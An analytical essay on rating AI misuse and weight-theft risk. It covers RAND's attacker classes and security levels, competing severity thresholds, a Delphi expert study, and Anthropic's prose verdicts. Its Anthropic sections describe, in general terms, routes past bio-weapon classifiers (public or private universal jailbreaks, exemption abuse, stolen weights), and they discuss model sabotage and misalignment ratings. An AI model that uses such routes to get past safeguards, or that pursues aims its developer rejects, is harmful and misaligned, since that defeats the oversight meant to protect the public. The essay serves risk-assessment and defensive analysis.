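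Most experts agreed that nobody could be confident about the feasibility of attacks specific to AI, either then or in the future. They also increasingly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk that deserved significant effort. A score of 3 for a criminal group's digital attack is therefore better supported than a score of 3 for a state's use of human intelligence.

### From scores to security levels

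RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a particular class of operation (SL3 is meant to stop OC3, for example). Each level includes the controls of the levels below. SL1 covers common measures such as multifactor authentication and basic staff training. At SL2, the developer keeps weights only on servers and has outsiders review its security. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and restricts staff to software that makes the weights hard to copy. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

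The scores help decide which level a control belongs to. A control against a given method goes into the lowest level whose class scores above 1 on that method. Suppose a method scores 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5. The control belongs in SL4, because OC4 is the first class to score above 1. If the experts raised the OC3 score from 1 to 2, the control would move down to SL3 and more developers would need it. If they instead raised the OC4 score from 2 to 5, the control would stay in SL4.

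For this purpose, all that matters is whether a method scores above 1 on the five-point scale. This is cautious, because a developer has to defend against a method even if an attacker would rarely succeed with it. It also makes rounding important. If expert opinion centres on 1.4, the score rounds to 1 and the control can wait for a higher level, but at 1.6 it can't. For the eight methods that only states can use, the score first rises above 1 at OC4 or OC5, where the experts disagreed most.

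RAND adjusted the levels over repeated consultations instead of applying the rule mechanically, partly because controls affect each other and partly because a good defence has several layers in case one fails. When experts gave conflicting advice, RAND looked for a reasonable compromise. This probably made the levels better, but an outsider can't recalculate them from the grid.

The claimed protection also becomes less certain at the higher security levels. A system at SL4 can "likely" stop most OC4 operations, while one could only "plausibly" claim that a system at SL5 stops most OC5 operations. RAND (2024) judged that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take around five years to develop and deploy.

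### Repeated attempts

RAND notes that a score applies to one operation and that the risk grows with repeated attempts. If ten independent attempts each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
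| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

A developer could therefore reach a security level that stops most OC4 operations and still lose its weights. If it stopped nine out of ten, for example, it would probably lose them if states launched ten such operations against it over a few years. Ten is plausible for a company whose models they badly want, since each of the leading states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

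Attempts may also not be independent, because RAND defines the likelihood of success to include the chance that the victim has the weakness at all. Suppose the 10% arises because one company in ten has the weakness, and any attacker of this class will succeed where it exists. Ten attempts against the same company then have the same 10% chance of success as one attempt, because the weakness is either there or not. Ten attempts against ten different companies would still have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

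Real cases fall between these extremes. A developer can test its own systems for the weakness to learn whether its risk is close to zero or close to certain. A government worried about a theft from any developer would care more about the 65%.

### What the grid leaves out

RAND gives several reasons why its scores may be too low. It considered each attack method alone, but real attacks usually combine several, and some attackers are much better than others at combining them. RAND covered this skill only indirectly, through the experts' advice on the security levels.

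The list of methods is also incomplete. RAND assumes that some methods are unknown to security experts, since states have used new kinds of attack for years or even decades before anyone else discovered them. Victims mostly take years to notice intrusions by advanced groups, so known cases are an especially poor guide to advanced methods.

Estimates of an attack's price can also overstate the expense for attackers that already own the tools. If a tool costs $500,000 to develop, a criminal group that needs it once must pay the full amount, but a state that already owns it can reuse it for very little. RAND's classes partly account for this because they list existing infrastructure separately from budget. An assessor who compared attackers by budget alone would miss the state's advantage.

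RAND mostly assumes the attacker is a foreign state trying to stay hidden. Weights are harder to protect if the intelligence services of the developer's own country are willing to use state power against domestic companies. The scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warns that some could change substantially.

However, the method also raises the scores by assuming that the victim has only basic security and by basing each score on the best attacker in the class. The scores for familiar digital attacks are therefore probably too high for a well-defended developer. The warnings about secrecy and unknown methods apply mainly to OC4 and OC5, and nobody outside government can say how large the error is for those classes.

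### Reusing the scheme for algorithmic insights

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) later applied the scheme to the theft of techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These are harder to contain than weights because they exist in documents, code and people's heads, and an employee may reveal one in a short conversation.

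The new report keeps the five classes of attacker and nine categories of attack from 2024. It lists 44 methods, six of them specific to insights. It also gives insights their own five security levels, so a developer could protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought attackers were more likely to target the weights.

The scoring changed more than the attacker classes did. Twenty experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, judged yes or no whether each method was feasible and whether a developer could counter it. The researchers combined these judgements into a score on a five-point scale. The score depends on how many experts said yes, so a method that all of them thought was just about feasible could score higher than one that half considered easy and half considered impossible. A 4 in this report is therefore not comparable with a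 4 from 2024.

The researchers also calculated "gap scores", which compare how capable the experts thought an attacker was with how well they expected the controls to work. The researchers used these scores to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. This was a useful addition because the 2024 scores had described a company with only basic security. However, the evidence for how well the controls work was still expert opinion.

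The experts considered several methods feasible even for OC1, mostly because these methods exploit the defender's mistakes, such as badly configured systems. They rated human intelligence operations as highly feasible for all five classes. They thought tampering with the hardware supply chain would be much harder for OC1 and OC2 than for the other three.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found that the experts' views differed by professional background. Some people from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. The choice of experts could therefore change the result, particularly for the higher levels. The experts disagreed much less about the first two levels, which consist mainly of good industry practice.

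RAND designed its levels in 2024 to fit the voluntary safety policies that AI developers were publishing. Those policies often named the threat actors developers should be able to stop, but had not yet set out concrete security measures. RAND meant the levels to fill this gap, though it offered them as information for security teams and not as a complete standard. The 2026 report takes the same position.

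While preparing it, the researchers sought comments from people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. They think most leading developers may already be taking the lower-level measures. The top two levels could require isolated facilities, strict vetting of staff, limits on travel and help from the government. Whether a developer should accept those burdens depends on how much harm a theft would cause, which neither report scores.

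## Rating impact: harm categories and severity scales

To rate the impact of misuse or theft, an assessor has to place losses as different as deaths, stolen money, leaked medical records and a rigged election on one scale. Some scales are anchored, meaning each level specifies a countable amount, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars. Others are unanchored and use words such as "serious" or "severe", so the reader has to guess how much harm the assessor meant.

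### Cut-offs in current use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for the most dangerous model capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deliberately set this bar high and covers lesser harms through its other safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is severe, plausible, measurable, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. In May 2026, OpenAI still called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

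California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a much lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a gang used a chatbot to cheat a million pensioners out of $2 billion, the loss would probably not qualify, because people directed the fraud and spread it over many incidents.

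Anthropic's February 2026 risk report uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, giving existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. The report does not attach a number to the term. Anthropic handles legal thresholds such as California's in separate documents, so the company uses the term in two senses. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the report describes damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19, again without a figure.

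Anthropic also published a broader approach to AI harms in 2025, with five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. For each, it considers likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, the technology's contribution and the feasibility of mitigation. It does not define levels or cut-offs for these factors, and some of them, such as likelihood, are not measures of impact. An assessor who lets likelihood influence the impact rating and then combines that rating with likelihood counts likelihood twice.

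The EU's Code of Practice describes systemic risk qualitatively, with no threshold for deaths or financial losses. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through products built on a model. Six further factors count towards classifying a risk as systemic: it grows with model capability, grows with the number of users, materialises quickly, sets off further harms, is hard to reverse, or could result in disproportionate damage from a few people or events.

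Suppose a terrorist group uses a model's expert advice to make a chemical weapon, and the attack kills 300 people and causes $5 billion in property damage.

| Definition | People | Money | Would the attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes, if the advice contributed materially |
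| Anthropic, "catastrophic risk" | No figure | No figure | Probably not, on the plain meaning |
| EU Code, "systemic risk" | No figure | No figure | A judgement on the Code's factors |

Numerical anchors let outsiders check a severity rating and let assessors compare it with what happened after an attack. Without them, two people can agree on "severe" while picturing losses a thousand times apart. But anchors work best for harms that people can count, and a lost election or a climate of fear has no obvious number. A sensible compromise is to use numbers for deaths and financial losses, and descriptions of concrete events for other harms.

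### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a scale of this mixed kind in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. They rated severity only for those of the 24 risks in which they claimed expertise.

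The researchers adapted their severity rubric from two earlier harm scales. It covers ten areas of harm, and the table gives five of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a brief local disruption | At most slight irregularities | At most a contained breach of basic data |
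| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | City-wide power cut | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services, hospitals unable to function | Systematic voter suppression | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
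| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power | Authoritarian takeover | More than 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Several countries without power | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

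The other areas are property damage (rated in the same monetary bands as financial loss), environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment of groups, and human and civil rights.

Placing two harms at the same level treats them as about equally bad, and some of these pairings are strange. Election interference and a loss of $10,000 are both "Minor". The ratio of money to casualties also changes along the scale. Severe starts at 100 casualties or $100 million, which is $1 million per casualty, while Catastrophic starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. SB 53's thresholds imply about $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. If OpenAI's "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" mean 2,000 people and $200 billion, its definition implies $100 million per person. These ratios show that the scales do not equate casualties with financial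 losses consistently, though nobody proposed them as the value of a life.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. After testing the rubric on six experts, they raised the financial threshold for Catastrophic from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some AI-related risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They left the top of Severe at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. One participant asked which level to choose for such a loss.

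Each expert spread 100 percentage points across the five levels to show how severe the harm might be over the five years to September 2030, once for each of two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make practical and cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The researchers kept the second description short to avoid steering the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

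Three of the 24 risks concern malicious use. The experts were most worried about the category that combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Under business as usual, its mean severity was 3.49 out of 5, between Substantial and Severe, and the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was 21.0%. With pragmatic mitigations, this probability fell to 12%.

One of the other two malicious uses was disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. The other was fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Neither was among the five most severe risks. With mitigations, the experts gave each a chance of catastrophe between 5% and 10%. When all 272 experts could name up to three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 22.1% chose disinformation.

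The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's public summary, notes that most established risk frameworks would treat such a probability as intolerable. The paper cites US guidelines for dams, but the comparison is weaker than it sounds because engineers can study dams that have failed, whereas these percentages are averages of personal beliefs. The researchers say that the figures are not calibrated frequencies and that small changes to the anchors could move a risk across the 10% line.

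A list of the top five also makes the ranking look more precise than it is. Three risks have the same mean severity of 3.49. One of them, "dangerous capabilities", has a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks. An AI-designed biological weapon could belong to either category, so adding the two probabilities would count some disasters twice.

### How far apart the experts were

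For weapons and cyberattacks, the mean was 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. The interval describes uncertainty about the mean, but it also allows a rough estimate of how much individual answers varied. Its width of 12.4 points implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. If all 84 experts who claimed expertise in this risk answered, the standard deviation of their answers was about 3.2 × √84, or 29 points. Since no answer can be below zero, a spread this large around a mean of 21% suggests that many experts gave catastrophe a small chance and a minority gave it a very large one.

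Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about this extreme end of the scale. The experts' typical ratings clustered around Substantial. This disagreement was greater for risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities, than for those with some precedent, such as cybercrime.

Some of the disagreement may have arisen because experts read the question differently. One expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already exceed the catastrophic level, which they took to be $20 billion a year, apparently by dividing $100 billion by the five years of the study. This expert was adding up losses from many attacks, so another who pictured a single $100 billion attack could accept the same facts and still give a low probability. SB 53 avoids this ambiguity by specifying a single incident, but it therefore leaves out steady losses from fraud.

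The panel may also be biased towards high risk ratings. All its members work on AI risk, some nominated themselves, and they rated only their own specialities. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a proven forecasting record do. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. However, one of those tournaments used a threshold of about 800 million deaths instead of one million, so the gap between the groups is hard to measure.

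### Combining unlike harms

An event usually causes several kinds of harm. The assessor can combine them into one rating, either by taking the highest level in any category or by adding the levels up, or can keep a separate rating for each category.

Two hypothetical attacks can be rated on four columns of the Delphi rubric. In the first, criminals use a model to shut down a group of hospitals, severely injuring patients but killing none. The attack causes $90 million in losses, and the criminals leak the records of 800,000 people. In the second, someone following a model's advice kills 150 people with poison and causes $500,000 in financial losses.

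| Attack | Physical harm | Infrastructure | Financial loss | Privacy | Highest level | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital attack | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Poisoning | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The poisoning rates as worse if each incident is scored by its highest severity level, but the hospital attack rates as worse if the levels are summed. Most people would find the sum perverse here, because it lets a data leak and a financial loss outweigh 150 deaths. On deaths and money alone, the hospital attack would be worse only if a life were valued at less than about $600,000.

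The sum also depends on how finely the rubric divides harm into categories. The full rubric has separate columns for property damage and financial loss. If the criminals had destroyed $50 million of equipment, an assessor could score the same loss at level 3 in both columns.

Using the highest rating in any category avoids these problems but ignores harm in the categories rated lower. OpenAI and California both use a version of this method, since an incident only has to pass the threshold for people harmed or the one for money. An incident with 51 deaths and no other damage passes the threshold in California's SB 53, while one with 45 deaths and $900 million of damage does not. By contrast, the top level of NIST's impact scale requires several severe effects.

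The Delphi experts had to give one answer for each risk across ten columns, so each of them combined the harms privately. The researchers suspect that some focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss. For a public rating, it is usually better to report each harm separately, so that readers who care more about deaths than privacy can find what they need. A developer deciding whether to release a model still needs a rule for combining the harms, and should choose it before seeing the scores.

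### The impact of a theft

The scales above fit an attack better than a theft of weights, because an attack does its damage and ends. A developer can't recall a stolen copy, so the impact includes whatever anyone does with it for as long as it remains useful. That period could be short if free models soon match the stolen one, or much longer if the thief can train the copy further.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to match the company's practices to new laws, defines systemic risk to include risks of severe harm from storing a model. Poorly secured weights could therefore count as a systemic risk before anyone has misused them, though the assessor still has to rate how severe the harm from losing them would be.

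The harm from a theft of model weights could be rated by how much the theft increases the expected harm from later events. Anthropic uses this method for sabotage by an AI model, another intermediate event. If sabotage made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, Anthropic would consider its expected harm about half that of the original catastrophe risk. For theft, suppose that an attack that kills 10,000 people has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, which is 20 expected deaths a year. If a theft raises the chance to 0.3%, it adds 10 expected deaths a year, or 30 in total if free models take three years to match the stolen one. Rating only the increase also avoids counting the same deaths twice.

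The next table illustrates how the increase varies with the model's capability and the holder of the copy.

| Who has the copy | Older model that free ones already match | New model far ahead of free ones |
|---|---|---|
| Rival company | Little to gain | Commercial loss to the developer, with little direct danger to the public |
| Criminal group | Little to gain | Fraud and cyberattacks that the developer can neither monitor nor block |
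| Rival state | Little to gain | Use in espionage or weapons work, and a smaller technological lead |
| Anyone, after a leak online | Little to gain | All of these at once |

An assessor rarely knows which row will apply, and a copy can move between rows if the thief sells it or is careless. A rating based only on the most likely thief would therefore understate the impact. But a state would probably keep the copy to itself, so assuming that every theft ends in a public leak would overstate the impact.

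Dollar figures are an unreliable basis for rating the severity of weight theft. Under the Delphi rubric, an assessor who used reported training costs would rate the theft of GPT-4 ($78 million) Substantial and that of Gemini Ultra (nearly $200 million) Severe. But the developer still has its model after the theft. The training cost is closer to what the thief saves, while the developer loses exclusive use of the model, which could be worth far more than the training cost or almost nothing.

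The lost technological lead is even harder to rate, because none of the rubric's ten areas covers it. An assessor could measure it in months. If a rival is a year behind and steals the newest weights, it catches up at once, but it may fall behind again if it lacks the know-how to build the next model. The government that was ahead would call this a serious loss and the government that caught up would not, so an assessor who wants a rating both could accept should look for harm to everyone, such as the developer responding by rushing out a less safe successor. The Delphi experts gave competition between developers and states, which includes this kind of racing, a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual.

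### How much of the harm to credit to the model

When someone misuses a model, that person, their other tools and the victim's weak defences also contribute to the harm. The impact rating depends on how much of the harm the assessor attributes to the model.

One Delphi expert raised this problem with a medical example. Some statistical formulas overestimate how well certain patients' kidneys work, so these patients are less likely to receive transplants, and some die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all of those deaths or only the ones that would not have happened otherwise. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance would not cover, in which case many of them might have died anyway.

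The rating of a misuse can depend on whether the assessor counts all the harm or only the harm that AI adds. Suppose a fraud ring would steal $80 million a year without AI and steals $120 million with it. Counting the whole fraud puts it in the Severe band, which starts at $100 million, while counting only the extra $40 million makes it Substantial. The expert who thought cyberattacks had already passed the catastrophic level was counting all the damage from attacks that involved AI, although many of those attacks would presumably have happened without it.

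Counting only the harm that wouldn't have happened without the model is usually the better approach, but it can count the same harm twice. If an attack needed both a model and a piece of hacking software, this method attributes the whole attack to each, and the shares add up to 200%. Splitting the harm equally brings the total back to 100%, but the equal split is arbitrary.

The assessor also has to decide what would happen without the model. As with marginal risk, one model makes almost no difference if the attacker would otherwise have used a competitor's. SB 53 partly rules out this argument, because it excludes information only if it is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot. The law does not define how large a contribution has to be to count as "material".

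Evidence can narrow the range of estimates for the share of harm attributable to the model. Uplift trials show whether a model helps with a task, and investigators can sometimes learn which steps of a real crime depended on it. But nobody can observe what the same attacker would have done without the model, so the share remains a judgement even after the event.

Some of these disputes don't affect the rating because the severity levels are wide. Another expert estimated that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war in Ukraine. Both ends of that range are Severe on the Delphi rubric, so the rating is the same despite a hundredfold uncertainty about AI's share. The fraud ring's losses are close to a cut-off, so even a threefold uncertainty changes its rating. In such cases an assessor should report both the total harm and the part credited to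 the model, and name the alternative used for comparison.

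## Written risk assessments that end in a verdict

Anthropic rates its most serious risks in prose. Its assessors describe a threat, set out the evidence, explain what the controls do and end with a verdict such as "very low but not negligible". Its February 2026 risk report contains four of these verdicts, on sabotage by its own models, the automation of research, misuse involving existing chemical and biological weapons, and misuse involving new kinds of these weapons. The section on existing weapons best shows how the method works because the controls matter most there.

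### From the threat to the evidence

The threat in that section is an individual or small group with limited resources who uses a model to obtain a weapon. Anthropic narrows this to biological agents that could cause a pandemic. It thinks chemical weapons are less likely to cause harm on that scale, since an attacker would need many smaller attacks and the authorities could detect the early ones. On likelihood, Anthropic thinks AI could materially increase the number of such attacks, but that current methods leave much uncertainty. NIST's scales would require an assessor to pick one of five levels, but Anthropic gives no rating before it turns to what its models can do.

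| Evidence | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day planning trial | 2.53 times uplift (Opus 4) | Threshold of 2.8 |
| Three days of questioning by biosecurity specialists | Substantially more risk at some stages, with critical errors remaining (Opus 4) | No threshold |
| Two sets of long virology tasks | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) and 0.912 (Opus 4.6) | Threshold of 0.8 |
| Virology questions with images | 48.3% (Opus 4.6) | Human experts, 22.1% |
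| Four tests of laboratory biology | Above the human baseline on all four (Opus 4.6) | Human baseline |

The planning trial comes closest of these to measuring uplift. It compares people who used Claude Opus 4 with a group that had only the internet and scored 25%. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2.8 between the two scores, equivalent to a score of 70% with the model, as the point at which a model would need its enhanced protections, called ASL-3, instead of the baseline set, ASL-2. Anthropic reports a score of 63% plus or minus 13 points for Opus 4, which is below the threshold, though the range extends above it. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, scored 42% plus or minus 11 points, so even the top of its range was well below the threshold.

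Anthropic gave Opus 4 the enhanced protections anyway, because it no longer felt able to rule out that the model needed them. It has since required them for every model with similar or greater general capabilities, and it saves the expensive trial for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2, so nobody ran the trial on Opus 4.6. That is a sensible use of money if the purpose is to choose protections, but it means the verdict on Anthropic's most capable model at the time was not based on a direct measurement of how much it would help a novice.

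### How long an attacker would need help

The main control is a set of classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic also pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak they find, and more than 100 of these hackers have been active in an average month. Anthropic vets customers who need an exemption from the classifiers. One life sciences company can hold up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users have them. US officials with security clearances can use unblocked models on classified networks.

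How much protection this gives depends on an assumption about the attacker. Anthropic expects that building a biological weapon takes months and that a non-expert would need dozens of answers spread over weeks. To be much help, a jailbreak would therefore have to keep working across many questions without making the model's answers worse.

In 2025 Anthropic predicted that jailbreaks of this kind would be publicly known on at most one day in every five to ten. If the true figure were one day in ten, someone who needed help on thirty separate days would get it on about three of them. Someone who could get everything useful from one long session would only have to wait for a day when a jailbreak was publicly known, so the same controls would give much less protection. Anthropic says it has less confidence in its safeguards if short interactions are enough.

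As of February, it knew of no such jailbreak that had been public at any time in the previous six months. But it had found others privately, and they had taken longer to fix than it hoped.

### The eight threat variants

Anthropic then lists eight ways in which a threat actor might get sustained help from a model with enhanced protections.

| Variant | Route | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
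| 1 | Uses a publicly known universal jailbreak | The most likely route, but such jailbreaks are "rare" |
| 2 | Finds a private one alone | "Plausible", but searches find few, and most weaken the model |
| 3 | Gets a private one from someone else, for example on a black market | "Unlikely", since several things must go right |
| 4 | Exploits a trusted customer's exemption | "Unlikely, though not implausible" |
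| 5 | Steals the weights for a private copy | "Very challenging for the majority of attackers" |
| 6 | Uses an unguarded copy that another thief has spread | "Unlikely" |
| 7 | Redacted | Redacted |
| 8 | Learns enough from questions that seem harmless | "Unlikely", because of how the classifiers work |

After considering these routes and the weaker models that it thinks contribute little, Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

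The entries in the last column do not all describe the same thing. "Rare" describes how often a jailbreak is available, "very challenging" describes how hard a theft would be for someone who tried, and "unlikely" seems to describe the whole route. Anthropic doesn't say whether "unlikely" means unlikely this year or unlikely ever. It also doesn't explain how it combined the eight judgements, although the chance that at least one of several unlikely routes succeeds can be higher than the chance for any single route.

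The company has good reason to withhold variant 7, since describing a weakness could help someone exploit it. But nobody outside the company can evaluate that variant, so readers must take the judgement about it on trust, even if they accept the other seven.

### Weight theft in words alone

Variants 5 and 6 are the report's ratings of weight theft as a route to these weapons. Anthropic gives neither a score nor a probability. It believes its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim.

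In RAND's terms, the exclusions cover the insiders in OC3 and most of OC4 and OC5. They matter less for variant 5, where the threat is a small group with limited resources stealing a copy for its own use. Most such groups would fall into OC1 or OC2. "Very challenging" is a reasonable answer for them, although it describes only how likely an attempt is to succeed, not how many groups will try.

Variant 6 depends much more on the excluded attackers. A state or a well-placed employee could steal the weights, and the copy could then leak to people who could not have stolen it themselves. Anthropic answers that it would notice a widely available copy and act against it. That works for a stolen model offered as a public service, but less well for files passed privately between people.

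None of the four verdicts rates weight theft as a harm in itself. For example, the verdict on known weapons would not cover the loss if a rival state stole the weights to catch up technologically. Writing about the August 2026 report, thezvi complained that Anthropic still treated state-backed attackers as outside the scope of its weight security, even though it now had a stronger model that he thought would be extremely bad to lose.

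### What "very low" means

Anthropic does not attach a probability, time period or number of deaths to its verdicts in the summary or in the sections on weapons. Readers have to infer what the verdicts mean from how the company uses the words.

Anthropic calls a catastrophe from new kinds of weapons "highly unlikely", because someone would have to try to make such a weapon, succeed and then release it. Yet it rates the risk "low, but with substantial uncertainty", which sounds higher than the "very low" it gives to known weapons. The verdict must therefore reflect the size of the harm and the state of the evidence as well as the likelihood.

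Anthropic also rates both marginal and absolute risk "very low but not negligible". Marginal risk is what its own models add, and absolute risk is what the whole industry would add with similar models and practices. The two can differ greatly. In the invented market of ten developers at the start, one was eighty times the other. Either Anthropic thinks the two are close here, or the phrase covers a wide range.

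The company does not always distinguish the levels either. Its summary describes the risks from all four priority threats as "low", although the company has just rated three of them "very low". In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of the system card for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which had rated alignment risk "low" where the body of the document had "very low". This was probably a drafting error, but readers could not have told from the words alone which rating was right, because no published scale separates the two.

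### The case for a written argument

Supporters of this approach can argue that the most important facts about misuse do not fit in a grid. For known weapons, the best uplift trial used an older model, the score was just under a threshold, scores on other tests were well over theirs, and the value of the controls depended on how long an attacker needs help. A written assessment can give an attack's likelihood of success as "Low, if non-experts need weeks of guidance". A row in NIST's template could record the Low rating but has no natural place for the condition.

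Critics can then dispute the assumption directly, as thezvi did when Anthropic repeated it in August. He argued that a threat actor might be stuck on only one or a few problems, so a single conversation could make a large difference. This disagreement is more useful than a dispute over whether to enter Low or Moderate, which seldom leads to an experiment. Researchers could test thezvi's claim by giving some participants in a planning trial one session with the model and others several weeks of access, then comparing the results.

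Written arguments are also well suited to formal review. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from their company's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". They published the assessment with two reviews, one by Anthropic staff and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) later reviewed the February section on automated research, and would probably have rejected "very low" if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

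Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets rules for selecting reviewers and giving them access. Reviewers with enough access could judge redacted material, such as variant 7, for readers who cannot see it. But the Trust did not request a review of the August report, and thezvi thought it should request one next time.

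No rule connects the premises of a written assessment to its verdict, a weakness that review can expose but not remove. If an assessor using NIST's tables raises the likelihood of success by a level, the table determines whether the risk rating changes, whereas in a written assessment the author decides. thezvi complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points in the August report but did not change its conclusions. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the conceded points were minor or Anthropic had settled on the verdict first.

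### What moved the verdicts in August

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. The ratings had moved as follows.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, renamed misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
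| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

The clearest example of a changed verdict concerns misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer would reject, although this is neither misuse nor theft. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. A news report carried by Webull adds that the company thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose a more cautious rating because it had become less certain.

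An assessor can have good reason to raise a rating after losing confidence in the argument behind it, even if the argument has not changed. When a risk is small, most of it can come from the chance that the assessor has made a mistake. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 per year if the argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it has a serious flaw. An assessor who is 99% sure the argument is sound should put the overall risk at about 1 in 5,000. If a surprising incident lowers that confidence to 90%, the overall risk rises to about 1 in 900.

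Readers can't see how much of the rating is a margin for error. For new weapons, Anthropic states the uncertainty alongside the verdict, but for misalignment it raised the verdict a level to account for uncertainty. "Low" therefore means something slightly different in the two rows of the table.

thezvi also found a problem with the claim that the arguments still supported "very low". Anthropic had divided the total misalignment risk into parts and argued for a rating of each. One of these was the risk that someone deliberately engineers a misaligned model, which it rated "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so "very low" was not available for the whole. He himself leaned towards "medium". The catch supports the case for written arguments, since he could make it only because Anthropic had published the steps. It also shows that the company could publish a long, carefully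 divided argument without applying this simple check.

The rating for known weapons changed in a different way. Anthropic retroactively revised its February rating to "low" in the same report that disclosed the contractor chats without classifiers. The ratings as first published show the risk rising between February and August, but under the revised rating it was "low" throughout and the first verdict was wrong. A plot of these verdicts over time therefore depends on which February rating it uses.

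A developer can also reuse an earlier model's verdict for a new model. On 24 July, Anthropic noted in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the new model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had rated "very low" on alignment risk, and that it had found no new concerning alignment properties. Such comparisons save a great deal of work, but they also carry over any mistake in the original assessment. Three weeks later, Anthropic gave misalignment an overall rating of "low" in a report that covered Mythos 5, another configuration of the same model as Fable 5.

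### Numbers inside a written assessment

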